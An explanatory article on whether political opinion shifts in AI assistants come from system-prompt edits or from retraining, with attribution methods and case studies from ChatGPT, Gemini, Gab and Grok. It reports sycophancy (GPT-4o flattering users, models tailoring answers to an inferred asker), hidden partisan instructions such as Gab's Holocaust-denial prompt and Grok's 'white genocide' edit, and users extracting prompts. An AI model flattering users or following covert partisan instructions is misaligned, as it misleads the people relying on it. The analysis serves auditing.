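# Did the system prompt or the model change? Tracing political opinion shifts in deployed AI assistants

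## What can change in a deployed assistant, and what it means to locate a shift

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people. Their developers change them many times a year, and sometimes the political answers change too. An assistant that leaned left on taxes or immigration in the spring may lean right on the same questions in the summer. xAI's Grok became the best-known case in 2025. An *opinion shift* is a change over time in an assistant's answers to the same political questions, beyond the ordinary variation from one answer to the next. Locating a shift means finding out whether the developer caused it by changing the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, the trained model itself, or something else in the product.

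A change to the system prompt and a change to the model can look identical from outside. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) separates the model, which is the trained network alone, from the assistant, which is the product people use. The assistant includes the model and the instructions, classifiers, filters and serving machinery that the developer wraps around it. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of this, so an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

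### From question to answer

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in huge collections of writing. The developer then trains it further on example answers and on human rankings of competing answers. Political choices enter at this later stage, because someone has to write down what a good answer about abortion looks like, and the people who rank the answers apply those rules along with their own judgment. After training, the weights stay fixed until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Some developers offer *snapshots*, which are dated versions with fixed names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

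When a user types a question, the software adds the developer's own text, the *system prompt*, in front of it before sending both to the model. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt containing the instruction "provide healthy recipes". A user who then asks what to cook gets healthy recipes without having asked for them. System prompts often come in layers. The company that made the model writes one, a firm that builds an application on it adds another, and the user's message comes last and has the lowest priority. Each party sees its own text, but the user sees neither the company's nor the firm's. Asking the assistant to recite its instructions is unreliable because some system prompts include an order to keep them confidential.

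The effect of a text depends on its position as well as its content. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same information about a person's group (50 groups in all), sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six models produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt. Pasting a leaked or published system prompt into the chat window therefore does not reproduce its effect as a system prompt. Testing that effect requires the API, which lets programmers send text to a model directly, usually with a system prompt of their own or none, though the provider may still add hidden text.

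The model uses all this text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) describes a model as a probability distribution over all the answers it could give, with the distribution depending on the snapshot, the settings, the user's prompt and any hidden system prompt. Each answer is one draw from that distribution, so a screenshot from March and another from June could differ even if nothing in the product had changed.

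### Search, filters, routing and memory

Web search adds retrieved pages to the text the model works from, so an answer can change because the news has changed. This affects most answers to election questions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with more than 600 prompts about the US midterms, in which two Claude models triggered a search 92% and 95% of the time. If a tester compares such answers from June and October, differences between them can come partly from changes on the web.

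Filters can also change a political score. A classifier may block a question before it reaches the model, or a filter may alter an answer before it reaches the user. If a new filter blocks the questions on which an assistant used to lean furthest left, the average over the remaining answers moves right even though no opinion has changed. It is safer to count refusals as a separate outcome, as Timoneda does, than to drop them.

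The provider may also send requests to different models under one product name. Tschisgale and Wulff list ways providers can save resources when demand is high, such as shortening the input and routing requests to *quantized* copies of the model, which store the weights at lower precision and cost less to run. Product settings can change too. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort (roughly, how long the model works before answering) in Claude Code, its programming assistant, and users soon complained that the product had become less intelligent. The weights had not changed, and according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* the API was unaffected, so a tester who checked the model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

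Memory makes an assistant's answers depend on the account. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up new ChatGPT accounts and supplied statements typical of a Republican or a Democratic voter on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They stored the statements either as custom instructions (a text box for standing preferences) or through the memory feature, then opened fresh chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. The Republican persona received more answers about the "economy" and "local" matters, and the Democratic persona received more about "democracy" and "global" matters. The study is small, qualitative and limited to one version of ChatGPT, but it is reason enough not to track an assistant from a personal account, because the account's stored history grows between tests and that alone could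 look like a shift in the assistant.

### Why the source matters

Prompt edits and retraining differ in cost, speed, and the evidence they leave for others to inspect. In one non-political case, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the older weights was easier than producing new ones, which requires further training after the base model is finished. OpenAI had released five major updates of that kind in the year since GPT-4o's launch.

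A prompt is also ordinary prose, so people can read two versions and see what changed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had captured ChatGPT's system prompt before and after the repair. Someone had, and Willison posted a line-by-line comparison; the earlier prompt included an instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". Weights can't be compared this way, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's, and reading two lists of billions of numbers side by side would not reveal a policy.

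Reading the system prompt is not always enough to find the cause of a shift. Willison also quoted an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed the problem on a system message with "unintended behavior effects". In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI mainly blamed training, particularly a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both the retraining and the prompt line may have contributed, but neither account gives the size of either effect. A suspicious line is a hypothesis about the cause, which still has to be tested by running the model with and without that line. Some failures, such as Grok's in July 2025, have no matching line in the prompt.

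Developers also pursue the same political aim through both training and the system prompt. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes character training, which rewards the model for answers that fit traits such as discussing politics without taking partisan stances, and a system prompt with similar instructions, which can make "a substantial difference" to the responses. When Anthropic compared Claude with competitors, it ran Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without them. Each score therefore reflects the model's weights together with the presence or absence of a system prompt, and cannot be attributed to the model alone.

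### The four-cell table

The claim that a prompt edit caused a shift is counterfactual. It means that if the developer had left the prompt alone and done everything else the same, the answers would not have moved, or would have moved less. Let S(w, p) be the average score on a fixed set of questions when the assistant runs with weights w and system prompt p, with negative scores to the left and positive scores to the right. The old weights and prompt are w₀ and p₀, and the new ones are w₁ and p₁. The public used only (w₀, p₀) before the change and (w₁, p₁) after it. Identifying the source of the shift also requires the scores for the mixed combinations, (w₀, p₁) and (w₁, p₀), which may never have been deployed.

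Here is an invented example.

| | Old prompt (p₀) | New prompt (p₁) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights (w₀)** | −20 | +5 |
| **New weights (w₁)** | −15 | +20 |

The total shift is 20 − (−20) = 40 points. If we change the prompt first, the score rises from −20 to +5, a gain of 25, and changing the weights adds the remaining 15. If we change the weights first, the score rises from −20 to −15, a gain of 5, and changing the prompt adds the remaining 35. Both calculations are correct, so whether we attribute 25 or 35 points to the prompt edit depends on the order we choose.

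The difference between those figures is the *interaction*, the part of the shift that appears only when the new prompt and the new weights are combined:

S(w₁, p₁) − S(w₁, p₀) − S(w₀, p₁) + S(w₀, p₀) = 20 + 15 − 5 − 20 = 10.

Retraining could make the model follow instructions more closely, and the same line in the system prompt would then shift the new model's answers further than the old one's.

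Economists have argued over this problem for decades, mostly in studies of wage gaps. They commonly pick an order for the factors and report two numbers. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, objects that this assigns the whole interaction to one factor without saying so. She compares it to dividing the credit for a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, according to which went into the cup first. She prefers to report three terms, which in the example above are 25 points for the prompt alone, 5 for the weights alone and 10 for the two jointly. In her data for Romania between 1977 and 2011, changing preferences lowered the share of couples with equal education, while the interaction with changing education levels raised it by about as much. If the interaction were counted as part of preferences, their large effect would nearly disappear.

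Another answer is to average over the orders. For two factors, the prompt's share is

½ [S(w₀, p₁) − S(w₀, p₀)] + ½ [S(w₁, p₁) − S(w₁, p₀)] = ½ (25 + 35) = 30,

and the weights get ½ (5 + 15) = 10. This is the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games. Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024), in *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, set out why it appeals. It is the only rule that meets four conditions together. The shares add up to the total; a factor that never changes anything gets zero; factors with identical effects get identical shares; and shares for separate outcomes add, so that a prompt's share on economic questions and its share on social questions sum to its share on both. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) adapts the rule to a change in one observed metric of a running system, with the unobserved circumstances kept as they were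 on that occasion. That is close to the situation of someone looking at one assistant's shift in one particular month.

The average hides the interaction by splitting it in half, so it suits a reader who needs a single share but misleads one who wants to know what an edit would do. If the developer restored the old prompt now, the score would fall by 35 points, from +20 to −15, as the bottom row shows. Without any retraining, the prompt edit would have changed the score by 25 points. A tester who publishes all four cells lets readers work out whichever figure they need.

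Each additional part doubles the number of cells in the table. Weights, prompt and search give eight cells and six possible orders, and an outsider is unlikely to fill every cell. Kwon and colleagues apply the rule to groups of parameters that belong together in an economic model. A tester can also group parts, treating everything except the prompt as one block to keep the table small.

Anthropic's review of Claude Code describes a rare case in which a developer tested the effect of a prompt change on both an old and a new model. On 16 April 2026 the company released a new model, Opus 4.7, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Users who moved to the new model therefore met both changes at once. Staff later ran an *ablation*, in which they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and measured the result. On one evaluation, the new line caused a 3% drop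 for both the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with no sign that its effect depended on the model. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. This case concerned programming, but the same design can be used to study political opinions, although outsiders seldom have access to both models and both prompts.

### When a cell is missing

Developers retire model snapshots, so the old weights in the invented example might no longer be available. Nobody could then run them with the new prompt, and that score, x, would be unknown. A tester who recorded the old assistant's answers at the time would still have its score of −20. If the old prompt survives, running the new weights would give −15 with the old prompt and +20 with the new one.

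The tester still knows that the total shift is 40 points. On the new weights, the prompt edit accounts for 35 of them, so restoring the old prompt would undo that much of the shift. Retraining under the old prompt accounts for the other 5. The tester cannot know the effect of the prompt edit on the old weights, which is x + 20, or the interaction, which is 15 − x.

Kwon and colleagues handle missing cells by setting limits on the unknown value and computing the smallest and largest share those limits permit. The prompt's average share here is (x + 55) / 2, where x is the old model's unknown score under the new prompt. If we know only that scores run from −100 to +100, the share lies between −22.5 and 77.5, a range too wide to be useful. The range narrows if we assume that the new prompt would not have moved the old model to the left, and that retraining did not move the score to the left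 under the new prompt. Then x lies between −20 and +20, and the prompt's share lies between 17.5 and 37.5 of the 40 points. The prompt accounts for more than half the shift if x is above −15, which means the new prompt would have moved the old model more than 5 points to the right. Writing down what each conclusion assumes lets readers judge how plausible it is.

The same paper also gives a way to get a single figure, which is to choose the permitted value that makes the shares as equal as possible. In this example, that method would attribute 20 points to the prompt and 20 to the weights, when the true values are 30 and 10. I prefer the bounds because the equal split comes from the assumption, not from any measurement.

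If the old prompt is lost as well, both mixed cells are empty. The tester then knows only the total shift and cannot calculate how much of it came from the prompt and how much from the model. A closely related model may sometimes stand in for the retired one, but the tester has to show that the two behave alike on these questions.

### The noise baseline

Before doing any of this arithmetic, a tester has to measure how much the score varies when nothing changes, by putting the same questions to the same setup repeatedly.

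Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They set the temperature to 0, which should remove the randomness of sampling. Some of the models had no internet access, but their answers still fluctuated from day to day, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied considerably more than Claude 3 Haiku.

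Tschisgale and Wulff looked for a pattern in such fluctuations. They sent one fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months in 2025, 6,930 queries in all. They found no long-term drift, but about 20% of the variance in the averaged scores followed daily and weekly rhythms, which together could move the score by 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect server load is the cause but did not test this. Results from one physics problem on one model are not direct evidence about political answers, but it takes little effort to follow their recommendation to spread measurements evenly over at least a full week, with several repetitions each time. Otherwise, researchers who compare answers from a Tuesday afternoon in May with answers from a Sunday night in June may mistake a daily or weekly fluctuation for an update.

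Each model needs its own baseline, because models differ in how consistently they answer the same prompt. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten runs of an identical prompt in which models predicted survey respondents' answers. On one item, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.970 and 0.972 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement index where 1 means perfect consistency, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.600.

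Noise also affects some quantities calculated from the four-cell table more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each cell has a standard error of 4 points (the typical size of its chance error) and that the errors are independent. The total shift of 40 is a difference between two cells, so its standard error is 4 × √2, or about 5.7. The interaction combines all four cells at full weight, so its standard error is 8. An interaction of 10 could then easily be due to chance, while the prompt's average share of 30, with a standard error of 4, could not. A tester may therefore be quite sure that the prompt caused most of the shift without knowing whether its effect depended on the new weights. More repetitions shrink these errors, except in the cell that belongs to a retired snapshot, for which only the old recordings are available.

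### When the question changes instead of the assistant

S(w, p) is an average over a *fixed* set of questions, and small changes to those questions can move it as much as a real shift would. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tests models on matched pairs of questions that differ only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed ones. The paired terms are not perfect synonyms, as the researchers concede, so some of the reversals may be reasonable responses to a different description. Either way, someone tracking an assistant over time could mistake the effect of a reworded questionnaire for a change in the assistant.

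The way questions are written affects the stance that is measured. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared prompts that inserted a topic into a stock sentence with prompts that a language model wrote to imitate real users. The two kinds gave systematically different estimates of the same model's stance, most visibly when the question was meant to be neutral. The language of the prompt can matter even more. *Clash of Languages* (2026) covers 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, and attributes 62% of the systematic variance in the models' neutral position to terms involving the prompt's language, against 12% for terms involving the model. Most of the language effect varies by topic, so an auditor cannot apply one standard correction to all results in German, for example.

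A model's answers can also change with who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, kept the questions fixed and added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Across six models, the share of items on which the answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. A claim to be a progressive Democrat moved the answers about an eighth as far. One explanation is that the models already treat a survey question with no stated affiliation as coming from someone who expects a left-leaning reply. In support of this, they picked the Democratic option 75% of the time when asked what the person wanted to hear. But the baseline share was also close to the maximum, which left less room to move left, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

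This last result is a problem even for a tester who never changes the wording. If retraining changes how far a model adapts its answers to the apparent asker, its score on a fixed questionnaire will change, but users who state their politics may see a different change or none. The opposite can also happen. Timoneda found a product whose treatment of liberal and conservative users changed between releases while its average position stayed the same. The remedy is to fill the table several times, with different wordings and different stated askers, and to keep each version identical across dates. A shift that appears in every version is hard to attribute to the questionnaire. If it appears under only one wording, the tester has learned something about how the assistant responds to that wording, and should report that before calling the shift a change in political opinion.

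## Before 2025: changes were measured but their source was seldom known

The first attempts to track an assistant's political answers over time involved models that are now several generations old, and most could not show whether a change came from a prompt edit or from retraining. They are still useful because they show how testers found out which comparisons can separate the two.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months its political answers were changing. Brookings' *The politics of AI* (2023) examined a complaint that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but not about former President Trump. Brookings confirmed the refusal in mid-April 2023 but got the Trump poem when it tried again in early May. These two checks cannot show whether retraining, a prompt edit, a new filter or chance caused the change.

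*Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, also from 2023, used proper questionnaires but had the same difficulty. On one online test, ChatGPT scored 2.8% right-wing and 11.1% liberal, whereas the researcher David Rozado had earlier found roughly 30% left-wing and 45% liberal. The paper attributes the difference to OpenAI's updates. But Rozado had mostly used the 9 January version, which was no longer accessible by 15 May, so nobody could compare the two versions directly. The interface had probably changed too. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, a 2024 review of such tests, lists the later study's model as gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI announced for its API in March 2023. Rozado's January answers must have come from the chat product, with whatever instructions OpenAI had given it.

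### Dated snapshots and the 2023 drift study

By the summer of 2023, OpenAI's API offered March and June snapshots of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared these snapshots on eight tasks, including an opinion survey. For the survey, they added the instruction "Pick the best single option" to 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, supplied no system prompt of their own, and set the temperature to 0.1.

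GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions (about 1,470) in March and 22.1% (about 330) in June. When asked about America's future standing in the world, the March version predicted that the country would become less important. The June version replied that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question, but 27% of its answers changed between the two snapshots. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers ran each snapshot twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one. At those rates, chance would account for about 40 to 105 changed answers, but about 400 changed. The study does not sort the changes into left and right, so it shows that GPT-3.5's opinions shifted but not in which direction.

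GPT-4's failure to answer is harder to interpret. OpenAI may have trained it to avoid opinion questions, but the June version had also become worse at following instructions in general. When Chen and colleagues asked it sensitive questions and told it not to write "sorry" or "as an AI model", it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. The survey prompt also told the model to pick an option, and it might have stopped doing so for the same reason. Either way, a political score for the June version would be based on the roughly one-fifth of questions it still answered.

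An early version of the study tested whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, but used only primes. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) reports a second test with 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so the apparent loss of skill was a change of default answer. Political questionnaires are open to the same criticism. If agreeing with most statements counts as left-wing, a model that starts to disagree by default will appear to have moved right.

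### Why a snapshot points to the model

OpenAI explained its naming system in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). Programmers who requested "gpt-4" got the latest version, and OpenAI automatically switched them to the new model on 27 June 2023. They could keep the March version by requesting "gpt-4-0314", which OpenAI promised not to change in ways that would affect its outputs.

Requests to these names bypass the ChatGPT app and its system prompt. If gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613 give different answers to the same question, an edit to ChatGPT's instructions cannot be the reason. In the four-cell table, this comparison would add a third column, with old and new weights but no product prompt. It shows that the model changed, but not what ChatGPT's users saw, because the app's prompt could have strengthened or cancelled the change.

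A snapshot can also include more than the model's weights. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger "safety layer". If that layer was a separate filter that OpenAI served with the new snapshot, outsiders could not have distinguished its effect from that of retraining. Outsiders also have to take the company's word that a pinned version stays the same.

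Snapshots also expire, and requests that name a withdrawn model fail. OpenAI first planned to withdraw the March versions in September 2023, but postponed this until at least June 2024 after customers objected.

### The rightward move on the Political Compass

Evidence about direction came mostly from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu gave the test to successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and published the results in early 2025 as *"Turning right"?*

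According to Hedrih (2025), in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, the team worked in developer mode, kept earlier answers from influencing later ones, left the randomness setting at its default and used three accounts in case the answers depended on the user. Hedrih reports 3,000 responses per model, while Desmarais (2025), in *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds*, reports that the questions were repeated more than 3,000 times per model. The difference affects precision, because 3,000 single answers would make only about 48 complete questionnaires.

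All versions stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart, but the newer ones sat further right. ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* identifies two of the newer versions as GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and GPT-4-1106, both November 2023 snapshots. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* reports that the shift was statistically significant on both economic and social issues, and larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.

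Liu and colleagues suggested that the shifts might come from different training data, adjusted moderation filters, unplanned "emergent" behaviour, or adaptation to users, whose questions might reflect events such as the war in Ukraine. Adaptation to users would itself involve retraining, because users can influence only the next version, and only if OpenAI trains on what they wrote. Liu and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 had more users and shifted more, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence. They also wrote that the shifts "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets". It is unclear how they could have known this, since OpenAI disclosed neither its datasets nor its filter settings. ChatGPT's own system prompt is an unlikely cause, because the tests were run in developer mode, which bypasses it.

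*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a better-documented comparison for the size of such a move. It reports 100 runs of the test on each of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314. The average economic score went from −6.59 to −5.40 and the social score from −6.07 to −4.73. A randomly chosen GPT-4 run scored to the right of a randomly chosen GPT-3.5 run about 91% of the time. The difference is therefore real, though the paper calls it negligible, and some of it may come from GPT-4 answering less strongly. GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 31% of its answers and GPT-4 for 3%. Milder answers pull a score towards the centre even if the model never changes sides on any statement.

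Comparing results across studies is riskier still. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* lists two earlier tests that put GPT-3.5 at about −4 and −3 on the economic axis, against the −6.59 of Weber and colleagues. These gaps between testers are more than twice the gap that one tester found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The procedures differed a good deal. One study asked the model for its own choice and for what an average Democrat and an average Republican would choose, while the other took the most common of 20 answers. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test is not a valid survey instrument and that it exaggerates the bias of GPT-3.5 in particular. If it exaggerates the bias of later models less, part of the rightward move comes from the questionnaire.

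Later studies that asked other questions, however, found a shift in the same direction. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) tested dated versions from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 with several wordings of each prompt, and the newer models appeared less left-leaning. *Changing Tunes* (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks and found a small rightward drift that often coincided with new releases. That timing is consistent with retraining, but companies often change other parts of a product on release day too.

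### Gemini and Gab: suspicion falls on the instructions

In February 2024 Google launched a feature in its Gemini app that generated images of people, and paused it three weeks later because some of the images were historically wrong or offensive. The incident raised the same question of which part of the product caused the behaviour, though it was not an opinion shift because there was no earlier version of the feature to compare.

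Users suspected that Gemini was adding hidden text to their image requests. PhoneArena's *Google's Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time* relays a claim on X that Gemini inserted terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before passing a request to the image generator. Some users also reported that when they asked for a person holding a sign, the inserted words appeared on the sign. If genuine, those pictures are better evidence than a chatbot's description of its own instructions.

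Google's explanation was vaguer. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president, blamed "tuning" that was meant to make Gemini show a range of people but didn't account for requests where a range made no sense. He added that the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended, but didn't explain why. "Tuning" could mean further training, an instruction to the chat model or a rule for rewriting requests. The post does distinguish the app from its underlying models and identifies the image generator as Imagen 2. Sending the same requests directly to Imagen 2, with and without the suspected extra words, would have tested the users' theory.

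In early 2024, Gab, a far-right social network, launched almost 100 chatbots, including versions of Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that the default bot, Arya, responded to prompts designed to expose its instructions with text that included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines". The text also told the bot to believe that the 2020 election was rigged.

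A recited prompt can be incomplete or invented, but this one stated political positions outright, and a developer who wants those answers has an obvious reason to write it. Nobody outside Gab could tell from the leak how the same weights would have answered without the instructions, or whether Gab had also trained the model to comply. The weights probably mattered too, since one user who gave the text to Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, reported that it refused to follow the instructions. Researchers tested Arya more systematically in 2026.

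### Anthropic publishes Claude's prompts

Leaks were a poor basis for comparing dates because they showed a prompt only when someone happened to extract it. During the argument over GPT-4, Willison (2023) had complained that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story". On 26 August 2024 Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps. Willison (2024) noted that the first release covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that each prompt was dated 12 July 2024, and that Anthropic promised to keep the page up to date. Alex Albert of Anthropic, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior*, said the company would log changes to the default prompts on its website and mobile apps, and that these prompts did not affect the API.

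Anthropic also labelled its models by date. Willison's *Anthropic release notes* records the company's statement that it would change a model's API name, such as claude-3-haiku-20240307, after any update to the model. An outsider who noticed a political shift in Claude could now check both the prompt log and the model's name. If the prompt had changed but the name had not, the edit was the first explanation to test, and the tester could send both versions of the prompt to that model through the API. If only the name had changed, the tester could give both models the same prompt. If both had changed and the old model was still available, the tester could try each prompt with each model, which would take four runs.

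The log began in July 2024, so it could not help trace earlier shifts, although Anthropic's Amanda Askell had explained a Claude prompt in detail that March. The log covered default prompts but not filters or the systems that serve the model. Geeky Gadgets reported at the time that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its "inference pipeline" had not changed, but outsiders could not check that from the published prompts.

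## February to May 2025: Grok's prompt edits are exposed and xAI publishes its prompts

In early 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not publish a log of prompt changes as Anthropic did, but it deliberately did not hide Grok's instructions from users. Grok failed publicly twice between February and May, and xAI blamed a prompt edit each time. It began publishing the prompts after the second failure.

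### February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February. On 23 February, users on X posted a line from its instructions that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". As Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, the line surfaced when users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation.

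Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the edit on X. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him blaming an employee who had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted the line once users pointed it out. His confirmation makes this better evidence than the 2024 Gab leak, where outsiders had only the bot's recital. But his word is the only evidence for who made the edit and why.

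The line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) and a user's post that the Latin Times reproduced. It therefore changed which pages Grok was supposed to rely on. A tester who asked the same question with search turned off might have noticed no difference.

When Nolan questioned Grok for a report published on 24 February, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation". This is consistent with the prompt edit having been reversed, but it is only one answer. It is unclear when the employee added the line. Grok 3 was about a week old, so users had few earlier answers to compare, and they had received the new weights and the new line within days of each other. In the same week, Grok gave users answers saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin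 said the company had patched that too, but the patch could have been a prompt edit, a filter or something else.

### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. Other users had asked about Medicaid cuts or the renaming of HBO Max. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

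xAI explained itself late on Thursday. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the statement, which dates an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt to about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process. xAI said it had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), but it named nobody and did not publish the altered text.

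Many people suspected a system prompt edit before xAI confirmed it. According to Platformer, two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, and didn't care about side effects, would edit the system prompt. The speed of the change is better evidence of a prompt edit here than the strangeness of the replies, because changes inside a model can also make it obsessive. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of Claude that was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge by finding and amplifying the internal features that represented the bridge, but that method takes much more work than editing a prompt.

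Grok itself may have revealed some of the missing text. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes an instruction that Grok said was in its prompt, to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". The second part matches what users saw, but the first matches less well. In the reply about the pitcher, which Czopek quotes at length, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described the narrative as "imagined".

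The instruction may have been real, and Grok may have followed it only partly because its training conflicted with it. The text Grok recited also included an instruction to acknowledge the issue's complexity, which could have softened the replies. Alternatively, Grok may have made the text up or pieced it together from posts about the affair, since it can search X. Outsiders could not settle this by running the same model with and without the instruction, because they did not have the real text.

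This also may not have been much of an opinion shift in the sense used so far. The most obvious change was in the subjects Grok raised. A questionnaire that scored its stance on South Africa might have shown little or no difference, because Grok presented both sides when it raised the subject.

The cause of another Grok answer from the same month is harder to identify. Grok said it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because numbers could be manipulated for political ends. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, a report in the newsletter The Batch, this answer came after the South Africa replies, and xAI attributed it to the same unauthorised change. But the South Africa replies had stopped within hours on 14 May. If xAI had restored the prompt before Grok gave the Holocaust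 answer, the edit can't have been the direct cause. Outsiders couldn't check this because xAI's statement said when the prompt was edited but not when it was restored.

### How a dated record of edits works as evidence

In its 15 May statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and to let the public comment on every change. GitHub stores files in folders called *repositories*. Each saved change, or *commit*, has a date and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the first published prompts included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical".

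When an assistant with such a repository starts answering differently, the tester first looks for a commit made shortly before the shift and reads what it changed. The tester then dates the shift by finding the last answer of the old kind and the first of the new kind to the same question. Grok's replies on X are unusually easy to date because each is a public, timestamped post, at least until someone deletes it. Finally, the tester looks for a later commit that undoes the change and checks whether the old answers return.

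In the four-cell table, this compares (w₀, p₀) with (w₀, p₁) and then with (w₀, p₀) again, provided the weights stayed the same throughout. The return to p₀ matters most because deleting a line from the prompt should not fully undo a shift caused by a new model. OpenAI's repair of the flattering GPT-4o changed both the prompt and the weights within two days, so a tester who saw the flattery fade could not have been certain which change caused it.

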